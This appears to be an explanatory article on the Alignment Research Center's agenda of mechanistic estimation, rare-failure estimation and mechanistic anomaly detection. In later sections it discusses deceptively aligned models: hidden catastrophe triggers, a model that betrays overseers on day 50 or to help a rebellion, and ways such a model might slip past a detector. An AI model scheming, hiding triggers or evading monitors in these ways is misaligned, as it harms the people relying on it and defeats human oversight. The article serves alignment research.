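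4. **Something to align to** means a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their results, which ARC has spent little time on recently.
5. **Mechanistic anomaly detection**, which Winer lists as optional, would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons.

Most of ARC's recent results concern mechanistic estimators.

### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results. If the output has variance V, the expected squared error is V/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses sampling as the benchmark for the center's methods. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation.

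The simplest version is about networks with random weights. For every network design M, there should be a mechanistic estimator G that takes the weights θ, runs for about as long as N runs of the network, and satisfies

E_θ[(G(θ, N) − E_x[M_θ(x)])²] ≤ (1/N) × E_θ[Var_x(M_θ(x))].

E_x is the average over random inputs and E_θ is the average over random weights. The left side is the estimator's squared error and the right side is the error of sampling. The estimator can do badly on a few networks if it does well enough on the rest.

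Trained weights are not random, so a stronger version covers every θ but also gives the estimator an explanation, π, of about the same length as θ. The task would be too easy if π could state the answer, so ARC adds a second input, c, and asks for the average output at a random c. The estimator must do as well as sampling on average over c, and π is too short to list the answer for every c.

In a further version, an algorithm has to find π by watching the training, without using much more computing than the training itself. If explaining a model took as much computing as training it, the total would double. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would easily justify that.

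The principle is bold because, as Wu and colleagues at ARC point out, it would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies instead of running games.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behavior resembles checked behavior. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole, so an estimator can't conclude that two neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated in 100 samples. Winer connects this with deceptive alignment. Many neurons together could be deceptive even though a single neuron cannot, so he wants to divide the calculation into pieces too simple to be dangerous alone and too independent to work together.

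He illustrates the rule with a question about prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The problem is to estimate the average of λ(i) over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

Suppose someone calculates λ for m = 1,000 of these numbers, chosen at random, and finds 520 +1s and 480 −1s, for a total of 40. The sampling estimate is 40/m, or 0.04, which assumes that the other numbers show the same imbalance. The mechanistic estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. It starts from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one value reveals nothing about another, so the thousand known values change only a thousand of the roughly one billion terms in the sum. The sampling estimate breaks the rule because it treats the chosen numbers as representative, not because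 they were chosen at random.

If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is far better. Winer notes that the values have been proved to average zero in the long run, and says the values' independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Since November 2026 there has been a proof of the hypothesis, found with AI, but it does not establish independence. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the sum of the first N values grows more slowly than N raised to any power above ½. A sum of coin flips grows at roughly that rate, so the hypothesis justifies an estimate close to zero. But neighboring numbers could still, for example, have the same value more often than not. A separate conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla covers such patterns.

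The same caution can produce terrible estimates. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A mechanistic estimator raises its estimate only to 100/2¹⁰⁰. If the circuit always outputs 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why to estimate the average correctly. ARC is confident that a short explanation exists because of the no-coincidence principle.

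With a good explanation π, the estimator can do better than sampling. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple argument gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But if only the first ten bits affect the output and π includes this fact, the estimator can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 settings of those bits. If it has time to check only 512, it should count the rest as half 1s and half 0s, and its advantage over sampling becomes small. This is why ARC conjectures only that estimators can match sampling in general. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

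### Cumulants, layer by layer

ARC's most developed estimator works on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of deep network. Each layer calculates weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to each sum. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how to predict the average output of a particular network with random weights, without running any inputs through it.

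They keep track of cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. The method, cumulant propagation, goes through the network as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Each has variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
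2. Calculate the cumulants of the first layer's weighted sums. This step is exact, because they follow directly from the weights and the cumulants of the inputs.
3. Approximate the activation function with a polynomial and use it to estimate the cumulants of the layer's outputs, up to some maximum order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and return the estimated means of the final outputs.

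A tiny network shows why the higher orders matter. It has one input, X, and its first layer outputs ReLU(X) and ReLU(−X). Each output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Their covariance is −0.16, because one is always zero when the other is not. A second-layer neuron adds the two outputs and applies ReLU again. The sum has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.36.

The sum is the absolute value of X, which is never negative, so the second ReLU changes nothing and the neuron's average output is 0.798. Treating the sum as normally distributed gives an estimate of 0.824, which is too high because a normal distribution would include some negative values, which ReLU would raise to zero. Including the third-order cumulant, which measures the distribution's asymmetry, lowers the estimate to 0.802.

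In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is closer to a normal distribution and the higher cumulants are smaller. Wu and colleagues find that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once do not shrink as the network gets wider, so they had to handle these separately. When they did not, the error stopped falling with width.

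Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of their method needs about n times less computing than sampling to reach the same accuracy, if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions had an error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count only arithmetic operations. The current code spends most of its running time on other work, which they expect to be fixable.

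The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has applied similar methods outside neural networks. One problem asks for the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of every one of k given random directions. Each condition contributes a factor of 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails, so the probability is the average of the product of these factors. ARC's algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time, each time replacing the result with the best simple polynomial approximation. ARC describes its methods for such random products as relatively general. They can also estimate how often a random logical formula is true, and the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s (a quantity similar to the determinant).

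### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest in May 2026 to find better methods for deep networks. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. The rules allow sampling, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the organization strongly expects the best possible algorithms not to use it at all.

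AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best-performing methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and that depth is hard for cumulant methods because errors build up from layer to layer. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, ARC's own third-order method beat sampling by a factor of 46 at a depth of 4 but only 1.3 at a depth of 32, where it also became unstable. Two teams did well by replacing random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. Another team used a quick mechanistic calculation to identify neurons that are almost always on or off, then used its samples on the rest. Mechanistic analysis was therefore more useful for guiding a sampler than for replacing it. The survey leaves out the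 methods of the public ranking's leaders, who had not published them.

For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to help cumulant methods. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of a Kth-order method grows with the Kth power of the ratio of depth to width. This ratio fell from 1/8 to 1/64, so the conjectured limit on a third-order method's squared error fell by a factor of about 500. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an August entry that gave 75% of the weight to a method that propagates covariances and 25% to sampling. Its result was about 25% better than its baseline. Entries closed on October 17.

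The first phase is evidence against ARC's expectation for networks of that depth, at least with the methods found so far. It does not contradict Wu and colleagues' theorem, which applies to networks of fixed depth as width grows. Wu and colleagues say they do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth increases without limit.

### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

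Random networks are only a starting point, because any dangerous behavior would come from training. ARC hopes to begin with an estimator for the untrained network and adapt it at each step of training. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

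In 2025 ARC also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the last set of weights trained. Cumulant propagation may fail even for these networks, because training can make some high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones. ARC found a way to record the important structure in π but had only partly worked out how to calculate the answer from it.

*AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, shows how hard it can be to understand even small trained networks. It is a collection of networks that ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into another with 432 weights but did not fully understand it. According to *AlgZoo*, fully understanding a model with billions of weights probably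 requires first being able to easily understand one with a few hundred. ARC needs an algorithm that can find explanations, which people need not understand, but it does not yet have one that works reliably on networks of this size.

### Failures too rare to sample

A harmful behavior that occurs less than once in N inputs will probably not appear in N random tests. The tests will then give an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Such behavior still matters, especially if someone searches for inputs that cause it. Estimating these probabilities is called low probability estimation.

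In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They generated eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words, and chose words or word fragments that a model would output next with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about four billion times on each kind of text. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the chosen output.

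Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common. If this makes a certain input 10,000 times more likely, the method counts each occurrence as 1/10,000 of one, so the estimate stays correct on average. The other two methods used the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to extrapolate to rare ones. The better of these split the activity into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It could then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, turning 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones.

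Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the recombination method. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the rare output, which may be impossible. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a number that nobody can factor. Training against failures that importance sampling finds is also essentially adversarial training, which developers already use. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the recombination method's estimate can be biased, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent.

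Cumulant propagation did better on random networks. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it output 1 only when its input was above 3, and estimated how often this happened. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error under 30% of the true value. For events that rare, sampling is worse than guessing zero. They hope that training on such estimates could make a model avoid a dangerous event that never happened in training.

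David Matolcsi worries that the probabilities that matter for safety will be smaller than the estimate's error. With N samples, sampling estimates a small probability p with a typical error of √(p/N). If p is one in a trillion and N is a million, the error is one in a billion, which is a thousand times p. An estimator would then have to be more than a thousand times as accurate as sampling to bring its error below p.

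*Competing with sampling* gives an example of how structure might allow this. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. But suppose the model also contains a hidden trigger that makes all three conditions hold on one input in a trillion. The true probability is a million times higher than the estimate, even though the trigger barely affects the model's average behavior. A deceptively aligned model could contain a trigger like this, so the explanation would have to include it. ARC hopes to detect such structure as training creates it, but does not yet have the tools.

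## What has to be explained in a network trained on real data

A network that picks out the second-largest number in a list does a purely mathematical task. A language model also learns facts about the world, and some of those facts have no explanation inside the network. Matolcsi centered his 2025 criticism on this problem because he thought it was where the project was most likely to fail. ARC recommends his series of posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. He recalls that while he worked at ARC, researchers often put off their hardest questions until they had dealt with this one.

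### Facts that come from the world

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appeared together in its training data. They appeared together because a man of that name became president, which has its own causes in politics and economics. The weights contain the association between the words but none of this history. ARC calls such an association an empirical regularity, and an explanation of GPT-2 has to take it as given.

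It is difficult to decide which regularities from the training data to accept without further explanation. If one of them were that a model behaves well in every test in which developers ask it to, the explanation would be no more informative than the tests, because a deceptively aligned model would show the same regularity. In 2025 ARC had no rule for accepting the fact about Obama without further explanation while requiring one for good behavior.

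At that time, ARC expected to find brute facts even in purely mathematical systems. For example, chess players value a queen at nine pawns. The rules of chess determine how strong a queen is, but nobody knows how to derive the number from them, so ARC imagined treating it as an empirical regularity. Christiano later called this scary. If the queen's value can be a brute fact, it is hard to say why "the model tells the truth" can't be one too.

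### Deciding what to explain first

In 2025, ARC planned to have a program search for explanations using a limited amount of compute, set as a percentage of the compute used in training. A loss function would reward the program for explaining what mattered most, without drawing a line between the two kinds of fact. By the time the compute ran out, the program should have explained everything that could hide deception. ARC uses the term "capacity allocation" for the problem of directing this search.

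Matolcsi describes how a search for better explanations could go wrong. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that one law accounts for both. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that merely listed them. A program that looks for better explanations might therefore use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never used, and never get to deception. Such discoveries could take any multiple of the compute used in training.

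One remedy would be to explain only as much as the model itself has learned. Matolcsi doubted that this idea could be made precise, and it has little meaning for the small networks that ARC was studying, such as the one that finds the second-largest number. Ignoring the model's picture of the world and explaining only its reasoning wouldn't help either, because people have many mental habits they can't explain, and he expected the same of AI systems.

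Another remedy was to limit the explanation to catastrophic behavior. Suppose developers trust a weaker model that can reliably recognize a catastrophic action if it runs for a very long time. Checking everything the stronger model does this way would be too slow. But the search program could treat the two models as one large network and explain only why that network so rarely reports a catastrophe. This should direct the search toward the parts of the stronger model that matter for safety. ARC had no method for tracing the report back to those parts.

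A more hopeful commenter compared the problem with gradient descent. Developers lower the loss, and the network memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack" but learns a general rule for falling apples and falling pears. Nobody programs that difference, and before language models worked, a skeptic could have doubted that training would produce it. Minimizing a loss function for explanations might produce the same difference, so that an explanation takes as given only what gradient descent had memorized. Deceiving someone on purpose takes reasoning, so the program would not treat "the model acts deceptively" as a memorized fact.

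Matolcsi answered that he was still unconvinced. He thinks of deep learning as a preference for simple models combined with evidence from data, and that preference does not rule out a model that schemes. He thinks the search for explanations is harder, because it must reliably explain scheming, which makes no difference to the model's performance in training, while ignoring the countless other facts that make no difference either. His answer seems right. The analogy gives a reason to expect sensible choices about whatever affects the loss, but deceptive alignment is dangerous because it doesn't affect the loss.

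### What ARC changed in 2026

When Christiano returned to ARC, he replied that the plan no longer needs capacity allocation for explanations. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, including the value of a queen. If a chess program loses its queen against a particular opponent, an estimator should be able to calculate that the program is now, say, 96.2% less likely to win. The estimate should also be more accurate than one made by playing out a number of games.

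If X is a quantity from a random network, the explanation π in the estimator G_m(X | π) can be empty, as it is in cumulant propagation. If X comes from a trained network, π has to describe the structure that training created. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for a single π with roughly a trillion numbers. Given this π, the estimator should be as accurate on typical quantities from the trained network as it is on quantities from a random network with π empty. A very specific quantity that takes n bits to specify may require another n bits in π.

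Every network also has many details with no structure behind them, such as the exact share of 1s that a circuit outputs when only ten of its input bits matter. These details don't belong in π. The estimator computes them when asked, and its estimates become more accurate as its computing budget, m, grows.

A program would build up π during training to make sense of the whole model, not to answer questions chosen in advance, so the program would have no list of behaviors to rank by importance. If training never connected the apples with the Moon, π presumably need not connect them either.

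This answers the objection about capacity allocation by requiring ARC to capture all the structure that a network has learned. Previously, ARC only needed to explain the behaviors that could hide deception. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. He sees an advantage in this because bolder claims are easier to refute and ARC will find out sooner whether it is failing. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it usefully.

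### Learning about the world from samples

No estimator can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so somebody has to look at the data. In his June essay for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer argues that this doesn't undermine the ban on trusting samples, because gradient descent has heavily optimized the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimized the world in that way, unless someone has deliberately poisoned the data. ARC would therefore learn facts about the data from samples, take those facts as given, and derive the model's behavior from them mechanistically.

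Winer's simplest case is an input that follows a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model outputs 1 only when its input is above 3, which happens about 0.13% of the time. Running the model on 1,000 samples will typically give one or two such outputs, and an estimate of their probability based on that count will typically be off by 86% of the true value. Using the samples to estimate the mean, and then calculating the probability from the formula for the normal distribution, reduces the typical error to about 10%. But this improvement depends on knowing that the distribution is normal. Nobody knows a formula for the text that people type into a chatbot, so ARC would have to learn a description of it with methods like those used to train the model.

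Christiano's answer to the question about Obama is that the facts ARC learns from data should be as simple as possible. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny set of weights. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it exactly requires describing the model. It could still be a fact about the data if somebody had drawn inputs at random and thrown away any on which this model would misbehave, but no ordinary learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. ARC wants a huge collection of simple facts from which it can derive the model's performance.

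ARC therefore doesn't have to separate brute facts from other facts, but this approach works only for behavior that the model computes from something simpler. A function with random values has no description shorter than the list of those values, so there is nothing more to explain once a model has memorized the list. Christiano expects misalignment to be different because it requires a model that does interesting work internally, such as planning and drawing inferences. He thinks a smaller set of facts about the data will then be enough to derive the behavior.

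Christiano handles outside tools in the same way. Matolcsi asked how an explanation based on a model's weights could cover its success with a Python interpreter or a search engine. Christiano would treat "the calculator gives accurate results" as a fact about the environment and learn it by prediction. That seems reasonable for a calculator, but the approach is harder to apply to people and other AI systems, whose behavior is difficult to explain without mentioning their goals.

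ARC again faces the problem of capacity allocation, because it has to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano wants to learn roughly the same facts as the model, although the law of gravity may again look attractive because it is simpler than a long list of falling objects. He proposes learning everything about the environment that is needed to predict the model's loss, and thinks this will include at least everything the model could have learned. How much else it would include, and what resources learning it would take, are open questions.

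Nobody has tested this part of the plan. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on it, though he thinks it has become a series of bounded technical questions. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and inputs known only through samples among the problems they have not solved. Christiano says ARC could test the separation of data from computation pretty quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. ARC can't yet do that even for all the small networks in *AlgZoo*.

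ARC has suggested chess as a more ambitious test. Researchers would first estimate White's chance of winning from a given position when both sides move at random, more accurately than they could by playing out games. They would then take a small network that scores chess positions and explain why its scores agree with the results. ARC's rough guess is that this would be halfway to explaining a language model. Matolcsi would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a less ambitious result, a single method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks.

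### Whether a computer can find the explanations

Christiano describes ARC's agenda as two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, a form of the no-coincidence principle, which he thinks is very likely true. The other is that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it, which he thinks is less likely than not.

His evidence for the second bet comes from the history of mathematics. Working by hand, mathematicians have found thousands of interesting patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviors, so perhaps it could find the explanations too, if researchers knew how to set up the search. The history is only partly encouraging, because Chebyshev noticed his bias in the primes decades before anyone could explain it. A developer could not use an explanation that took that much longer to find than the model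 took to train.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made the bet more concrete with an argument in its earlier work. If developers find a model by trying every possible setting of its weights, and the model's explanation is no longer than the model, then trying every possible explanation takes no more time. If they instead make small random changes to the weights and keep those that lower the loss, the argument has to hold at every step, so a small change to the model must never require a larger change to its explanation. ARC thought that if it could handle this case, it could plausibly handle gradient descent. But the argument does not cover explanations longer than the systems they explain, as in the Game of Life.

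Matolcsi noticed a practical problem with the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) plan to have a program build π by monitoring training. If a company only adds further training to a base model it built years ago, the program will not have monitored the original training, so ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

If the bet fails, ELK may have a more basic problem than the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had assumed. ARC had no strong argument that an efficient search can always find a network that distinguishes plans that keep people safe from plans that tamper with the cameras, and no convincing counterexample. If the search can fail, even perfect labels would not be enough to train an honest reporter, and it would be misleading to say that the model "knows" about the tampering. Christiano's intuition was that a proof that this search is feasible would probably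 suggest that finding explanations is feasible too.

In 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and extending them to models trained on real data. If the agenda was going to fail, he thought ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi put the chance of success at roughly zero, and admitted that this might sound overconfident.

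Hilton would be satisfied with an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers can convincingly apply to neural networks. He thinks this goal makes the best case for the research, and he expects the framework to be useful for something even if ARC's current plans for using it turn out to be wrong. Matolcsi agreed that a framework like this would be exciting but doubted that it could avoid the problem of empirical regularities.

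Hilton conceded the point for any realistic use in alignment, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data. The only exception he and his colleagues could think of was estimating how often a model causes a precisely defined catastrophe on precisely defined inputs. For instance, a second neural network could turn random numbers into realistic inputs, which would make the whole question mathematical. But that second network would also have learned from real data, so ARC would have to explain its behavior too.

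## Detecting when a model acts for an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) originally wanted to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a familiar behavior has an unusual internal cause. Christiano set out the plan in a 2022 post for ARC.

In the vault from ARC's work on ELK, a model predicts that the camera will go on showing the diamond. The usual reason is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame looks like the last. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the usual explanation fails because the atoms did not stay in place. It would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances are too weak to change it, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same structure behind.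 Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond while the camera keeps showing it for the normal reason. If somebody did, he would be willing to define that as not stealing the diamond.

The explanation has to describe how the weights produce the prediction. Saying that the model predicts a diamond because gradient descent trained it to match reality is not enough, because this is equally true when the model correctly predicts a picture of a fake.

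### Unusual mechanisms and unusual inputs

Christiano starts with a function, f, that runs the model and measures one property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. Developers have a set of inputs, D, on which they trust the model's behavior, and f varies across D around its average, E[f]. For a new input, x*, they want to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on D.

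Suppose f is the sum of two numbers, a and b, that the model calculates. On D, a ranges from 8 to 12 with an average of 10, and b is always 0. On the new input, a is 10 and b is 2. The total of 12 is within the normal range, but the mechanism is anomalous because the increase of 2 over the average comes entirely from b.

Ordinary anomaly detection would miss this. Xu gave Filan the example of a factory that measures its products and discards any that are several standard deviations from the average. Applied to a model's inputs, this method can also raise false alarms. If a model that has learned to add receives larger numbers than it has ever seen, the input is unusual, but the model is not behaving anomalously if it adds them the same way as before.

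Christiano gives another example from the Game of Life, where a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. In the training data, whenever the second of two sensors registers a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, the same glider has passed both. Later, two separate gliders reach the sensors 200 steps apart. The detector should flag this case because a different mechanism produced the same readings.

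### Leaving out the rare reasons

A real network will often have many reasons for the same behavior, and some tampering may slip into D. Christiano's algorithm therefore assumes only that bad reasons are rare in D. In the simplest case, the reasons never overlap, and each accounts for a known share of the times the diamond appears safe:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of cases in D | Does the algorithm flag a new case? |
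|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.6000 | No |
| A lock stops the robber | 0.3000 | No |
| An alarm scares the robber away | 0.0991 | No |
| A flood keeps the robber out | 0.0004 | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.0005 | Yes |

The algorithm doesn't know which of these reasons are bad. The developers only give it a number, ε, that they believe is larger than the total share of bad reasons. Here ε is 0.001. The algorithm then does the following:

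1. Find every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the cases in D, or 99.9%. Any of these sets might be the complete set of good reasons.
2. For a new input, calculate how much of the behavior each set explains.
3. Take the lowest of these results. If it is low, flag the input.

Every set must include the alarm, because the other four reasons together explain only 90.09% of cases. The same is true of the lock and of nights when nobody tries to steal the diamond. This leaves four possible sets. The set of all five reasons explains 100% of cases, the set without the flood explains 99.96%, the set without the tampering explains 99.95%, and the set without either explains 99.91%.

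If an alarm scares a robber away tonight, all four sets explain why the diamond appears safe, so the algorithm accepts the input. If someone tampers with the camera, the two sets without tampering don't explain why the diamond appears safe, so the lowest result is zero and the algorithm flags the input. It also flags a flood, because two of the sets leave the flood out.

To fix this, the developers need cleaner data, not just a smaller ε. The algorithm would accept the flood only if ε were below 0.0004, but then no set could leave out the tampering, so it would accept both. If the developers reduced the share of tampering in D to 0.0001, they could set ε to 0.0002, and the algorithm would still flag tampering but accept floods.

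Christiano describes an extreme case in which the diamond appears safe for a billion equally common reasons and ε is one in a billion. The algorithm could leave out any one of these reasons, so it would flag every input. Besides making ε smaller, he suggests having the AI choose plans so that each reason comes up about as often as it did in D. He considers such false alarms manageable.

The algorithm also depends on what counts as a separate reason. If it could split "a lock stops the robber" into a different reason for each night, it could always leave out tonight's reason and flag everything. Christiano wants the choice to be more like dropping terms from a sum than sorting individual cases into good and bad, but he gives no exact rule.

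### Catching a betrayal without defining one

The Alignment Research Center post also applies the method to deceptive alignment. Suppose a model that predicts videos is really trying to maximize the number of paperclips. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the world. Once deployed, it deliberately gives some wrong answers to help a robot rebellion, so its answers also vary with its strategy. The detector could flag this change of mechanism without a definition of deception or a description of what the model wants.

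In Xu's simpler example, a model checks every day whether day 50 has come and, if so, tries to take over. Training covers only the first 40 days. Any explanation of the model's good behavior in training has to include that this check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and the detector can raise an alarm before it is clear what the model will do.

Harmless checks can cause the same alarm. If the year was always before 2024 in a model's training data, every input would look anomalous once 2024 began. Xu is less worried about false alarms when new inputs come from the same distribution as D, and with a million samples in D, he expects them on only about one input in a million. That estimate is reasonable for any single mechanism, but it fails if there are very many rare ones. With Christiano's billion equally common reasons, a million samples would reveal at most 0.1%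 of them, and nearly every new input would involve one the detector had never seen.

After an alarm, developers could shut the model down, investigate slowly and carefully, and train it on the case. Christiano thinks a model that learns quickly would stop attempting betrayals after a few rounds of this. One reader worried that the training would instead select for models that evade the detector. That risk remains unless the detector catches every kind of betrayal, including the kinds this training makes more likely. Christiano also notes that in some situations even a brief shutdown could be catastrophic, and that in others nobody could judge the case even after an alarm.

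Matolcsi's more basic objection is that, at one level of description, a scheming model does not betray people for an unusual reason. It behaves well in training because that is its best way to gain power, and it later betrays people for the same reason.

A good explanation would also have to cover why behaving well was the best way to gain power, including the model's belief that it could not yet succeed. Christiano made a similar point in reply to a reader. If the model always decides to tell the truth on D, an explanation can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for everything the model does there. That explanation fails when the model decides to lie, so the algorithm flags the answer.

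This is a good reply if the model never acted on its hidden goal in D. But Matolcsi points out that it may already have done small harmful things in training that nobody noticed. If these account for less than ε of the behavior, the algorithm's explanation can leave them out, and the later betrayal still stands out. If they are more common, the algorithm may accept the betrayal as normal. Matolcsi never understood why ARC expected any definition of "usual" to be narrow enough to catch a schemer but broad enough to avoid constant false alarms.

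### A slow model as the standard

While Matolcsi was at ARC, its researchers often worked on an easier problem in which "anomaly" has an exact meaning. They assumed that developers have a trusted model, T, that takes a very long time to answer. The developers train a smarter model, U, to give the same answers much faster, but they worry that U is a schemer that will agree with T only until U is deployed. The task, called safe distillation, is to detect when U's answer differs from the one T would give, without using more time than U does.

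This might be possible because U has learned to solve the same problems as T. Even when U deliberately gives a different answer, its calculations may contain the right one. One vague idea was to match parts of U with parts of T that do the same job, then use those parts of U to predict T's answer.

Matolcsi thinks this is hopeless in the worst case. In chess, T could be a program that examines every possible continuation of the game, and U could be a strong neural network that chooses its moves quickly. The two will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how anyone would match the network's internal activity with parts of the program's search. The models might also use search engines or ask people for help, which brings back the problem of facts about the outside world. He concludes that a slow, trusted model clarifies what the detector should find but does little to help find it.

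### Honest defenses that look suspicious

Without a trusted model, developers can only compare new behavior with D, but they will want a capable AI to do things that never happened in D. Suppose D contains no attempted robberies. When a robber comes, the AI might stop the robber with a clever defense, or it might tamper with the camera. Christiano expects the algorithm to distinguish these two responses, but it may also distinguish the clever defense from an ordinary night and flag it as well.

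Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. He doubts that any definition would count this as the usual reason for the diamond to be in the vault but camera tampering as unusual. He expects a false alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC thought only something more outlandish would trigger one. Nobody can settle this without a working algorithm. In a comment on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Hilton named false alarms as one of the three objections that worried him most.

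False alarms matter less if the only aim is to catch a sudden betrayal and there is time to investigate each one. They matter more in an emergency, such as Xu's example of a meteor heading for Earth, which might require an AI to do something nobody has ever seen. Developers could not safely turn the detector off then, because an AI might use the distraction to start a rebellion.

Xu answers that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but anything may have kept it in the vault. Similarly, if an AI invents a new cancer drug, the patient should look healthy because she is healthy, even though the cause of her recovery is new. The detector should therefore ignore how the AI protected the diamond and check only how the diamond's presence leads to the picture. To do this, it must find the point in the network's calculations that corresponds to the diamond being safe, although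 nothing there is labeled "diamond".

### Two sensors and their common cause

Christiano proposed finding that point with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the cases in D, so the camera and the plate each detect it half the time. If their readings were independent, both would detect it 25% of the time. Instead, both detect it 50% of the time, because the diamond affects them both. The diamond's presence is the nearest common cause of the two readings.

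The new algorithm looks for a partial explanation that accounts for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors on D, say 99.9%. For the new input, the explanation must also account separately for why the camera shows a diamond and why the plate detects one. Among the explanations that meet both requirements, the algorithm chooses the one that accounts for the least of the sensors' agreement on the new input. If that explanation leaves the agreement unexplained, the algorithm flags the input.

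Suppose the AI builds a wall to stop a robber, which never happened in D. An explanation of either sensor's reading must include the fact that the wall keeps the diamond safe. To explain D, it must already include the fact that a safe diamond makes the two sensors agree. Together, these facts explain the agreement on the new input, so the algorithm accepts the wall.

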